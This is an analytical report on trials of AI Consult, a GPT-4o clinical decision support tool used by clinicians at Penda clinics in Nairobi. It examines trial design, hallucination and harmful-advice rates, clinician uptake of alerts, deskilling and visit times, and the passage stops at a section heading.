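The officers knew which group they were in because they could see whether alerts appeared. The consent process told patients that clinicians would use an AI tool, but patients did not know which group their officer was in, because nobody told them and officers did not show them the screen. The research assistants who later asked patients about their health did not know either.

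The expert panel consisted of six Kenyan family physicians, each with 10 to 16 years of experience in the country. They judged treatment failures from standard summaries that did not identify the officer's group, without seeing the AI's responses.

The panel also graded the records of 2,000 visits. It did so without knowing whether the officer had used AI, according to *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from the University of Birmingham, one of the institutions behind the trial. These grades have the same weakness as those in the rollout study, because a fuller record can earn a better grade even if the patient received the same care. In a separate task, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses to them, for which it had to see the AI's advice.

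### What counted as a treatment failure

The formal definition has seven components. A patient had a treatment failure if any of the following happened within 14 days of the visit.

| Component | Judgment it requires |
|---|---|
| Return to primary care with unresolved symptoms | Some: are these the same symptoms, or a new illness? |
| Unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care | Some: was it unplanned, and did it have to do with the first visit? |
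| Delayed or missed referral | A lot: should the officer have referred the patient, or done so sooner? |
| Inappropriate prescription | A lot: was the medicine wrong for this patient? |
| Missed diagnosis | A lot: could the officer have found the illness at the time? |
| Life-threatening event | Some: how close did the patient come to dying, and from what? |
| Death | Little about whether it happened, but some about its cause |

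The definition gives all of these equal weight, so a patient who returns with a lingering cough counts the same as one who dies. Researchers often combine outcomes this way when the worst ones are rare. Counting only deaths would have required a far larger trial. However, the total can hide changes in the individual outcomes. If a tool prevented two deaths but caused two extra return visits, it would appear to have had no effect.

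Research assistants in the trial telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 to ask about symptoms, further care and anything that had gone wrong. If a patient did not answer, they tried again every day until two weeks after follow-up had ended for the last patient in the trial. Someone who joined in April could therefore be reached for the first time in August and asked about the two weeks after the visit. With these repeated calls, the trial lost touch with only about 1% of patients, while the rollout study's calls missed about 61%.

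When a patient reported a possible failure, two physicians on the panel separately decided whether it met the definition and whether it was related to the original complaint. For example, if a patient treated for a cough broke an arm a week later, that should not count against the officer. The two physicians discussed any disagreement, and a third decided if they could not settle it. Before the panel started work, the researchers had written criteria for the components that need judgment and trained the panel to apply them.

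This procedure misses mistakes that do no noticeable harm. Suppose the child with diarrhea had taken five days of unnecessary metronidazole and recovered. The mother would have had no problem to report, so the panel would probably never have seen the inappropriate prescription. Treatment failure is much closer to a measure of whether something went wrong for the patient than of whether the officer made an error, although its definition includes several kinds of error.

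Good care can also result in a failure under this definition. An officer who tells a mother to bring her child back if the fever has not gone in three days may see more return visits than an officer who says nothing. AI Consult 2 encourages such advice, since its medication check can flag a plan that leaves it out. Some return visits that officers were right to ask for might therefore have made the tool look less useful than it was, though it is hard to know how often this happened.

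A study physician reviewed each death and hospital admission with the lead investigator before the panel made the final decision about its cause. An independent safety board looked at the data after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended stopping the trial.

### From 17,626 patients to 9,347

The research assistants screened 17,626 patients, and the main analysis includes 9,347 of them. The table uses the numbers from Agweyu and colleagues' flow diagram.

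| Reason for removal | Patients removed | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| (Screened) | | 17,626 |
| Did not meet the entry criteria | 6,713 | 10,913 |
| Declined to take part | 322 | 10,591 |
| No matching medical record | 13 | 10,578 |
| Saw officers from both groups | 306 | 10,272 |
| Saw an officer who had not consented to the trial | 570 | 9,702 |
| Withdrew | 11 | 9,691 |
| Lost to follow-up | 90 | 9,601 |
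| Saw several officers from the same group | 254 | 9,347 |

Patients who were ineligible or declined were never in the trial, so their absence is not a concern for the comparison. The 1,244 patients who agreed to take part but are missing from the analysis, about 12% of the total, matter more. Most of them are missing because of which officers treated them, not because of anything they did.

Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis "intention to treat," which means that they count all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who did not get that group's treatment. Researchers do this because departures from the plan are rarely random. If patients who get worse are more likely to see a second clinician, excluding those patients can remove failures from the results. If the tool also changes how often officers call in a colleague, the exclusions can remove more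 failures from one group than from the other.

By this standard, it is fine to leave out the 570 patients whose officers had not consented. Those officers were not part of the randomization, so their patients did not belong to any group.

In the trial, 306 patients saw officers from both groups. A strict analysis would have put each of them in the group of the first officer they saw. According to the paper's methods section, patients treated by an officer from the other group stayed in the intention-to-treat analysis, but the flow diagram shows all 306 removed before patients are divided into groups.

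The least convincing exclusion is that of the 254 patients who saw several officers from the same group. Agweyu and colleagues cite possible confusion about which group these patients belonged to, but there was none, because either all of a patient's officers had the tool or none did. The problem was probably that the statistical model links each patient to a single officer. Linking these patients to the first officer they saw would have solved it.

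Many statisticians would call this a modified intention-to-treat analysis. It probably did not distort the comparison much, because the 254 patients were split almost evenly between the AI group (130) and the control group (124), and officers also changed for ordinary reasons, such as the end of a shift. But the trial recorded only 196 treatment failures, and patients who need a second officer may well be sicker than average, so an analysis including all 560 would be useful.

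The same caution applies to the 90 patients lost to follow-up, 61 in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Both numbers are small shares of nearly 5,000 patients, but the difference of 32 is sizable compared with the roughly 100 failures in each group. If the missing patients fared like everyone else, they would have added about two failures in total. They would matter only if many of them couldn't be reached because they were seriously ill.

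A temporary mistake in Easy Clinic's settings gave some control officers access to AI Consult 2. The researchers recorded 45 violations, 0.4% of recruited visits, and corrected the settings. These patients stayed in the control group, as intention-to-treat analysis requires, which made the care in the two groups very slightly more alike.

Agweyu and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, which is meant to include only patients whose care followed the plan. It has 33 fewer patients than the main analysis, all from the control group and probably those affected by this mistake. The adjusted odds ratio was the same to two decimal places in both analyses. This is good evidence that the mistake did not matter, but it is little help in judging the larger exclusions, because both analyses leave out the same 560 patients who saw more than one officer.

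### Who paid and who had a stake

OpenAI paid for the rollout study and helped to analyze it and write it up. Ten of its 18 authors worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County. OpenAI, which sells the model, and Penda, which built the tool, were evaluating their own product, and OpenAI chose the raters. Hiding the groups from the raters made it difficult to bias individual scores, but it did not prevent bias in choosing what to rate or how to present the results. OpenAI published the findings alongside a description of Penda's "successful implementation."

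The trial was more independent than the rollout study. Agweyu and colleagues report that the Gates Foundation funded it but had no part in its design, analysis or publication. PATH, as sponsor, had formal responsibility for the trial and worked with the University of Birmingham and the Kenya Paediatric Research Consortium, a research nonprofit. The three authors who planned and carried out the statistical analysis came from Kenyan and British research institutions, not from Penda or OpenAI.

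Penda and OpenAI both had connections to the trial. Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, who led the rollout study, also co-authored the trial paper and hold stock options in Penda. Both helped design the trial, and Korom also worked on the software and data extraction. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance while it was developing AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues state that Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered this support, and that OpenAI had no role in the trial itself.

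PATH has a different kind of interest in the tool. Its chief AI officer, Bilal Mateen, secured the trial's funding and told NPR about working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. The Gates Foundation also funds NPR's global health team. NPR disclosed this in its story on the trial and said it was solely responsible for the content. In that story, NPR reported that the trial had not found better outcomes for patients.

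## How often the advice was right and how often it was followed

AI Consult can help a patient only if GPT-4o gives sound advice and the clinician acts on it. Physicians examined both in the 2024 audit of the button version and again in the trial, reviewing 1,000 red alerts in the latter. Ratings from the rollout study also cover visits that GPT-4o marked green, where a missed problem would be hardest to notice.

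### How the 2024 audit worked

From July to September 2024, clinicians pressed the AI Consult button in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (47%). This was well above the February to October average of about a fifth, probably because use was growing. Agweyu and colleagues sampled only visits in which the clinician had chosen the comprehensive consult, the longest of the four options. They drew 1,500 of these at random, keeping the same mix of ages. They used 30 to test the reviewers and dropped one routine follow-up visit, which left 1,469. If a clinician had asked for advice more than once in a visit, they counted only the first response.

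Penda's human resources department chose 30 Kenyan doctors from 162 applicants to be the reviewers. After a half-day workshop, they scored 30 test visits and had to come close to answers that four of the paper's authors, two of them from Penda, had agreed on. All the doctors passed. For each visit in the audit, a reviewer compared the clinician's notes from before the consult, GPT-4o's response and the final notes. A second reviewer independently scored one visit in ten.

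The audit compared notes from before and after the advice to see what clinicians did with it, but without a comparison group it could not show what they would have done otherwise. A clinician who pressed the button halfway through a visit might already have been about to order the test that GPT-4o suggested. Clinicians may also have saved the tool for harder cases.

Reviewers had safety concerns about 547 (37%) of the first set of notes, most often because of an unsuitable medicine or a serious possibility that the clinician had not considered. In 137 visits, they thought the potential harm was severe or life-threatening.

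### Hallucinations

Reviewers found hallucinations in 50 responses, or 3.4%. The audit defined hallucinations as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, which is broader than the usual meaning and includes some misjudgments.

In 14 of the 50 responses, GPT-4o misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. It expanded "FGC", which Penda's clinicians use for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". Eight others contradicted the notes. One said that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician had recorded nothing about dehydration. Another eight misinterpreted a measurement, such as an oxygen saturation of 95%, which GPT-4o flagged as abnormal. That reading is normal in Nairobi, where the air is thinner because the city is about 1,800 meters above sea level. Reviewers did not explain the errors in the remaining 20 clearly enough for them to be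 classified.

The strangest of these errors are probably the least dangerous, because a clinician who wrote "FGC" will spot the mistake at once. An invented statement that a child is not dehydrated is more plausible and could discourage a busy clinician from checking.

### Guideline agreement and harmful advice

Reviewers judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses (99%) agreed with local guidelines. This figure includes responses they rated "mostly" as well as "yes", and each response ran to several paragraphs, so one counted as agreeing could still contain a bad recommendation.

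Reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, or 7.8%. Only 14 responses failed the guideline question, so at least 101 of those 115 passed it. The 99% pass rate is therefore a poor measure of safety.

Of the 115 harmful responses, reviewers considered 37 a major concern and 78 a minor one. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines, in 54 responses, and missing a diagnosis that the clinician should have considered, in 37. Reviewers cited poor local fit in only three. This gives little support to the claim by Agweyu and colleagues that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenya, for example because it called for tests that the clinics did not have. Some of the unsuitable medicines may have been drugs that Penda does not stock, but much of the harmful advice would probably have been bad in any country.

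The number of responses judged harmful depends heavily on the reviewer. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the major cases again and found that many were judgment calls. Most were omissions, in which GPT-4o endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes rather than proposing a harmful one itself.

Korom and colleagues describe an earlier check in which Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random visits. The team could assess 99 of the responses and rated none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by the team's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 3 in 10,000. The team almost certainly used a narrower definition of harm than the doctors in the audit, or judged its own tool more leniently.

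Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the 115 harmful responses in the audit and found no patient who had been harmed as a result. However, a patient who got worse and went to another clinic might not have appeared in either source.

### Did clinicians prefer the harmful advice?

In the audit, clinicians took up 58% of the harmful recommendations and 22% of the beneficial ones. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show that clinicians were nearly three times as likely to follow bad advice as good.

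| | Harmful advice | Beneficial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 115 responses with a potentially harmful recommendation | 547 visits with a safety concern in the first notes |
| Taken up | 67 (25 fully, 42 partly) | 118 (67 with the risk removed, 51 with it reduced) |
| Share | 58% | 22% |
| What the clinician had to do | Sometimes nothing, if the problem was already in the notes | Change the notes |

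According to the paper's abstract, the tool fully removed the risk in all 118 visits, but the detailed results show that it did so in 67. The number 67 appears twice by coincidence.

The 547 in the table is inferred, because Agweyu and colleagues report the 22% without its denominator, and 118 out of 547 is 21.6%. A fairer measure would count only visits in which GPT-4o gave useful advice about the risk. Clinicians kept to a risky plan despite such advice in 362 visits, and the advice helped in another 118. It therefore helped in 25% of these 480 visits, which still leaves a large gap.

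The last row of the table probably explains much of the gap between the two percentages. Suppose a clinician has prescribed an antibiotic that the patient does not need. If GPT-4o's response supports the plan and the clinician changes nothing, the antibiotic stays in the final notes, and a reviewer can count it as harmful advice that the clinician adopted. If the response recommends against the antibiotic and the clinician changes nothing, the same prescription counts as good advice ignored. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 917 of the 1,469 visits (62%), partly because earlier poor answers had led them to distrust it. Such frequent inaction would produce a gap even if clinicians had no preference for bad advice.

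It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains, because Agweyu and colleagues re-examined only the major cases, and they call for research into the cause. In absolute numbers, the advice reduced a risk in 118 visits, and clinicians followed harmful advice in 67. These counts favor the tool, but they give trivial and deadly risks the same weight.

When clinicians acted on the advice, they usually changed the treatment plan. They did so in 436 of the 552 visits with changes, and they revised the list of possible diagnoses in 184. Reviewers considered the changes major in 194 visits and minor in 358.

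### The review of 1,000 red alerts

For each of the 1,000 red alerts from the trial, the expert panel rated the advice, judged how far the clinician had followed it, and decided whether the clinician's choice was justified. The table gives the counts from a flow chart by Agweyu and colleagues.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
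| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |

The panel considered 91.8% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

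The fall from 7.8% to 4.2% does not show that the tool had become safer. The audit's reviewers looked for any harmful recommendation in several paragraphs of text, while a red alert contains only a short reason and a suggested action. The panel also had a neutral option for doubtful cases.

The panel judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases, or 71.6%. In most of these cases (487), the clinician had followed part of the advice. Clinicians had ignored the advice in 214 and followed it fully in the other 15.

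The panel seems to have judged clinicians' decisions mostly by its opinion of the advice, and to have usually expected them to do everything that a good alert recommended. It approved of 180 of the 195 decisions to follow an alert fully, and it had also rated 180 of those 195 alerts definitely or mostly safe. It approved of only 86 of the 573 decisions to follow an alert partly, and 18 of the 232 decisions not to follow one.

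That standard is demanding, because an alert might call for a diagnosis of anemia, a test for its cause and advice on diet, and a clinician who adds only the diagnosis has still improved the patient's care. The panel also worked from records, so a sensible decision would look unjustified if a patient refused a test or could not pay for it and the clinician did not write this down. The 71.6% is stronger evidence that clinicians followed good advice only in part than that they ignored it.

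In the trial, clinicians at least partly followed 712 of the 918 alerts with safe advice (78%) and 25 of the 42 with unsafe advice (60%), whereas clinicians in the audit had favored harmful advice. The pop-up may have helped, but the measures also differed, since the trial counted whether clinicians followed the advice and the audit counted whether they removed a risk from their notes.

A greater worry is that much of the unsafe advice got past clinicians in both studies. Clinicians kept the harmful advice out of their final notes in 48 of 115 cases in the audit (42%) and rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe red alerts in the trial (40%). AI Consult relies on clinicians to catch GPT-4o's mistakes, and by these counts they caught about four in ten. The true figure could be higher, because some of the audit's cases were omissions that gave the clinician nothing to reject, and a clinician who partly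 followed an unsafe alert may have left out the unsafe part. With only 42 unsafe alerts, the trial's figure could also be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

A more basic limit is that the panel reviewed only red alerts, so it would not have seen a dangerous prescription that GPT-4o had marked green. The 91.8% is the share of those alerts that gave good advice, and a tool could score 100% on this measure while missing most of the mistakes in the clinic.

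### Do the colors match real errors?

The rollout study comes closer to measuring what GPT-4o missed. Korom and colleagues compared the final color of each check with ratings of the same visits by physicians who did not see the colors. Shadow mode allowed them to include clinicians both with and without the tool.

| Share of visits with an error in | Final color red | Final color yellow | Final color green |
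|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Investigations | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, the error rate rose from green to yellow and again from yellow to red, and each increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. A diagnosis marked red was more than twice as likely to contain an error as one marked green.

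The tool's colors match the physicians' findings only loosely, though. Physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits with a red diagnosis, but found one in about a fifth of the visits with a green diagnosis. A third of the green treatment plans had an error. A green check mark therefore means that an error is less likely, but doesn't rule one out. Penda's safety reports from the rollout include three cases in which the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative.

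Some of the mismatch between the colors and the physicians' ratings comes from inconsistency in the ratings. If the physicians marked some good visits as errors and missed some bad ones, the error rates for red and green would move closer together. The colors may therefore be more accurate than they appear in the table. But the physicians' rating instructions shared some criteria with Penda's prompts, which would make the colors look more accurate than they are.

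For investigations, the colors were no better than chance at identifying the visits where physicians found errors. One likely reason is that the physicians and GPT-4o used different criteria. The physicians counted only missing tests as errors, and a clinician who ordered needless tests could still get a three or four out of five on their scale. Penda's prompt also covers tests that do not suit the complaint. The 29% is imprecise because few visits ended with red for investigations (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%).

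By a rough estimate, most of the errors were in visits that ended in yellow. These visits had about 55% of the diagnostic errors, compared with 16% for red and 28% for green. They also had about 64% of the treatment errors, compared with 25% for red and 11% for green. These shares come from multiplying the error rates in the table by the number of visits that ended in each color. The table does not give those numbers, but they can be estimated from the confidence intervals, which get narrower as the number of visits grows. The intervals imply that about 315 of the rated visits ended with a red diagnosis, 1,400 with yellow and 1,240 with green.

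By this estimate, most of the errors that remained at the end of a visit were in visits that GPT-4o rated yellow, where a clinician with the tool could ignore the alert. The estimate understates how many errors the red alerts caught, because it leaves out those that clinicians corrected after seeing one. It still suggests that GPT-4o flagged a concern in most of the visits where physicians found a treatment error, but often only with a yellow alert, which didn't interrupt the clinician.

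Penda could interrupt clinicians more often by turning yellow alerts red, but many of the interruptions would be unnecessary. On the same estimate, about five in six visits ended with a yellow or red alert for treatment. All of these visits would then set off a pop-up about treatment, though physicians found no treatment error in over 40% of them.

The ratings also help explain why 45% to 50% of visits without the tool started with at least one red response. The main reason was probably serious gaps in the notes or the care, since treatment errors were common even in green visits and the trial's panel judged the advice appropriate in more than nine in ten red alerts. But some of the red responses must have come from an overly strict threshold, especially for diagnosis, where physicians disagreed with GPT-4o's final red more often than they agreed.

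## Why clinicians heeded or ignored the alerts

Clinicians at Penda never had to use the tool's advice. With AI Consult 1, they could choose not to press the button, and with AI Consult 2, they could acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. Both became less common over time.

### Asking for advice in 2024

Use of the button rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Obong'o and colleagues counted 1,871 uses in February 2024 and 20,085 in September, and most of the growth came after May. Korom and colleagues give a higher figure, about 60% of visits, which may come from the last months of 2024, after Obong'o and colleagues' count had ended.

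To find out why clinicians did or didn't press the button, researchers from PATH spoke to 42 staff at eight of the 16 clinics, including 26 clinical officers, 10 clinic managers and four nurses. PATH chose a mix of clinics with heavy and light use of the tool, then picked staff at random within them so that Penda could not select the tool's strongest supporters.

Seven clinicians recalled being skeptical at first or afraid that the tool would replace them. Training and encouragement from colleagues eased those concerns. By the time of the interviews, 18 people said they used the tool for many kinds of tasks. Another 10 used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision. Six used it only for complex or unclear cases, so it could not catch their mistakes in cases where they felt sure.

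Clinicians also came to prefer short answers. Between June and September, the long version alone fell from 22% of uses to 9%, while the short version alone rose from 40% to 58%. One clinician still chose the long version for difficult cases and for learning.

Fourteen of those interviewed said the advice was accurate most of the time. The main complaint was that it did not always suit the clinic. It sometimes named drugs that were not available in Kenya or tests that the clinics rarely did, and its advice on fluids for dehydration and drugs for diabetes could differ from the Kenyan protocol. One clinician said such differences can worry people who know the local guidelines, and Obong'o and colleagues concluded that the differences were a barrier to using the tool. Some clinicians also got no answer because the internet connection failed.

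Clinicians' ratings of the button version were 99.5% positive, compared with 94.5% for the automatic version in 2025. Some drop was likely regardless of the quality of the advice, because clinicians who get a pop-up may not want an opinion, unlike those who press a button to ask for one.

### The left-in-red rate

Clinicians didn't have to ask AI Consult 2 for advice, but they still had to decide whether to act on it. Penda tracked this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last response in at least one category was red. A red response will probably change to yellow or green if the clinician fixes the problem, and otherwise it stays red.

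Penda also calculated this figure for clinicians in shadow mode, who could not see the alerts. This comparison is essential because clinicians correct some problems during a visit without prompting.

At the start of the rollout, the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and worried that clinicians were ignoring good advice. But a clinician could leave a visit in red without seeing the alert. In the early weeks, red alerts did not always appear, and many responses came too late to be useful.

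The coaching that began in March aimed to lower the left-in-red rate. Each clinician with the tool was shown their own rate and decile ranking, and many were surprised by how they compared. Peer champions, the colleagues who promoted the tool at each clinic, gave weekly feedback, and Penda's managers recognized clinicians and clinics that used it well.

The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda had repaired the software shortly before the coaching began, so the effects of the repairs and the coaching can't be separated in these figures. The repairs were probably necessary, since coaching can't help clinicians act on an alert that arrives after the patient has left. But the personal rankings gave clinicians a new reason to act on alerts they could already see.

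Clinicians improved unevenly. At the start, the clinician who did better than 90% of colleagues left 20% of visits in red, and by the end that figure was zero. But the clinicians with the highest rates of visits left in red got worse again toward the end of the coaching period. Korom and colleagues suspect that this group had generally disengaged. If so, the coaching worked least well for the clinicians Penda most needed to reach.

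However, a lower rate is not always better. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Another got a red alert for incomplete treatment after giving a single immediate dose. If these clinicians were right, Penda's measure counted good decisions as failures. A clinician with a rate of zero may be excellent, or may be following some bad alerts.

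Ranking clinicians by alert color also gives them a reason to change their notes instead of their care. A sentence about follow-up might turn a red alert yellow, whether or not the clinician discussed follow-up with the patient. Physicians' ratings are a partial check on this, because the raters never saw the colors. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, and 13% fewer during the coaching period. The difference between the two periods is encouraging but not conclusive. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if the tool's true effect had stayed the same.

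### The trial without extra coaching

Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives or enforcement in the trial, although Penda's usual audits, peer review and performance feedback continued in both groups.

The trial paper does not report a left-in-red rate, so it is unclear whether officers resolved as many alerts as they had under coaching. The closest figure is 77%, the share of the 1,000 red alerts reviewed by the expert panel in which officers followed at least part of the advice. A visit can still end in red after a clinician follows part of the advice, so this figure is compatible with a high or a low left-in-red rate.

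The first month of the rollout doesn't reliably show what happens without coaching, because the software was still slow and unreliable. The trial began after these problems were fixed, and many of its officers had probably been coached during the rollout. Officers at a clinic that installed the tool without coaching might therefore benefit less from it than those in the trial did.

### Did clinicians learn from the alerts?

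Korom and colleagues also tracked how often the first response in any category was red, before the clinician could correct anything. During the rollout, this rate fell from 45% to 35% of visits among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes.

Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work and co-authored the study, told TIME that this was a surprise because "it wasn't what we set out to study." In the 2024 interviews, eight staff had already described the button version as useful for learning.

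Several other explanations for the fall are possible, but a change to the prompts seems an unlikely one. Penda was still adjusting them in February, and a more lenient prompt would produce fewer red responses. But that should have lowered the rate in both groups, and it fell in only one.

An early alert may also have improved the rest of the same visit. For example, an alert about the notes might prompt a clinician to ask about urinary symptoms, and the answer might lead to the right diagnosis. The first response to the diagnosis would then be green even if the clinician had learned nothing to use with the next patient. Korom and colleagues checked this by looking only at the history-taking categories, which come first in a visit. The rate fell there too, so help within the same visit cannot explain the whole effect.

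It is harder to rule out that clinicians learned to write notes that drew fewer red responses. The typical note from clinicians with the tool grew from about 500 to 600 characters during the rollout. Length alone probably doesn't explain the fall in red responses, because notes in the other group grew from about 400 to 490 characters without a similar fall. But clinicians with the tool could have learned which details to include without examining patients any differently. They had also attended Penda's coaching, so the alerts may not account for everything they learned.

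For treatment, the share of visits that started with a red response fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. Korom and colleagues interpret this as one important initial treatment error avoided for every seven to 10 patients. This overstates the benefit, because it counts every red response as an important error, and the colors only loosely matched physicians' findings.

The best test of skill would be to see how clinicians perform after the tool is taken away. The trial may have accidentally created such a test, since some of its control officers had probably used AI Consult 2 in the rollout and others had not. If the officers who had used it made fewer mistakes, that would be good evidence of lasting learning. Agweyu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

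### Could the tool erode skills?

Agweyu and colleagues raise the risk that clinicians who rely on the tool may get worse at working without it. Obong'o and colleagues say they did not study dependence. No study has measured this effect at Penda, so the closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI software to spot growths in the bowel.

The best-known result comes from a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, examines it in detail. In the study, 19 experienced doctors at four centers used AI software for some colonoscopies and not for others. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after.

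This might mean that the doctors had started relying on the software to do some of the looking. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor can find. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

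A newer Norwegian study found no lasting change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
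|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The study is too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors did no better with the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

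The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Polish situation is more worrying for Penda because it resembles an internet outage, when a clinician used to the alerts has to see the next patient without them.

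AI Consult 2 may protect skills because Penda clinicians have to enter a diagnosis before GPT-4o comments on it, whereas the colonoscopy software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a high-school mathematics experiment in which students with unrestricted AI help did better in practice but worse later without it. A version that guided students through the work largely avoided this harm. AI Consult 2 falls between the two versions, because its feedback follows the clinician's attempt but usually gives the answer.

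Clinicians at Penda could also become less careful while the tool is running if they treated a green check mark as a reason to stop looking. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 10 British specialists read breast scans with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the specialists' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop does not apply to ordinary work.

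### The time it takes

In the rollout study, visits took about a quarter longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If patients came one after another, that would cut the number a clinician could see from 4.6 to 3.7 an hour. Clinicians with the tool saw fewer patients over the study, a median of 395 compared with 428, although differences in shifts could also explain that.

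In the trial, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups. The middle half of visits lasted 8 to 17 minutes with the tool and 7 to 17 without it. The difference was statistically significant but, according to the confidence interval, no more than about a minute. Patients did not seem to notice, and 95% of those surveyed said the visit length was just right.

Part of the gap between the studies may come from how they measured time, since even the clinicians without the tool took two minutes longer in the rollout than in the trial. Coaching is another likely reason, because Penda pressed the rollout clinicians to resolve red alerts and to type their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, and both could lengthen the recorded time. If so, the tool added little time in the trial partly because clinicians weren't coached, and a clinic may not be able to match the rollout's rate of resolved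 alerts at the trial's speed.

Korom and colleagues found that visits with few responses from GPT-4o lasted about the same time in both groups, and that the gap grew with the number of responses. They infer that clinicians spent the extra time acting on the advice. That is plausible, but the comparison is partly circular, because each correction makes the software run again and adds another response.

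The tool can also save time. In the 2024 interviews, nine people thought the button version lengthened visits, while 13 said it saved them from looking for a colleague to ask. Measuring the length of visits would not capture the time this saved their colleagues.

### What clinicians thought of it

At the end of the rollout, Penda surveyed its clinicians anonymously. Thirty-six of the 57 with the tool (63%) and 23 of the 49 without it (47%) responded. All 36 respondents with the tool said AI Consult improved the care they gave, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Of the same group, 42% were very satisfied and 58% were somewhat satisfied.

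Clinicians who disliked the tool may have been less likely to reply to the survey. Of everyone who had the tool, at least 63% (36 clinicians) praised it and at least 47% reported a substantial improvement. The true figures are probably higher. The survey also came just after seven weeks in which their employer promoted the tool and ranked them on their use of it. Anonymity would have reduced the pressure to be positive but may not have removed it.

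Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who spoke to NPR, was more measured. She finds the advice helpful about half the time and says the rest is less helpful but seldom wrong. She still likes having the tool, and compares it to a superior who tells her when she is doing well and when she could do better. Hers is only one opinion, but it fits with the survey, since a clinician can value a tool overall and still find much of its advice unnecessary. Unneeded advice takes time to read, and one clinician who called AI Consult a good tool in the survey also asked Penda to cut down on the prompts.

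## Patients whose care the tool changed or failed to change

Vyonne Njeri, who finds AI Consult's advice helpful about half the time, told NPR that one of its alerts led her to find a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. He had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. A yellow alert then suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with her stethoscope and heard a whoosh, which can be a sign of a heart defect present from birth. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started him on medicine. He may also need surgery.

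The software had the boy's heart rate and symptoms and suggested an examination, but it could not listen to his chest. The alert changed his care only because Njeri acted on it when she was free to ignore it, recognized an abnormal sound, and knew where to send him.

Fever raises the heart rate, so most feverish babies with a fast pulse have nothing wrong with their hearts. For them, the same alert would probably be in the half of the advice that Njeri finds less helpful. But listening to a baby's heart takes very little time, so the suggestion can be worthwhile even if it rarely reveals a heart problem.

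Njeri said she would have missed the defect "on any other day" and sent the boy home. This is believable because she knows her own habits, but no one can check what would have happened without the alert. Another clinician might have heard the sound later, or the boy might have become ill enough to make the problem obvious. The alert gained him time, but how much that helped depends on the type of defect, which NPR does not name.

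The boy was not a patient in the trial, which stopped enrolling in July 2025. NPR reported in July 2026 that his visit took place "a few months ago," and Penda may have changed the model or the prompts by then. Even if he had been in the trial, a missed defect would probably not have counted as a treatment failure as long as he got over his cold within two weeks.

### Clues already in the record

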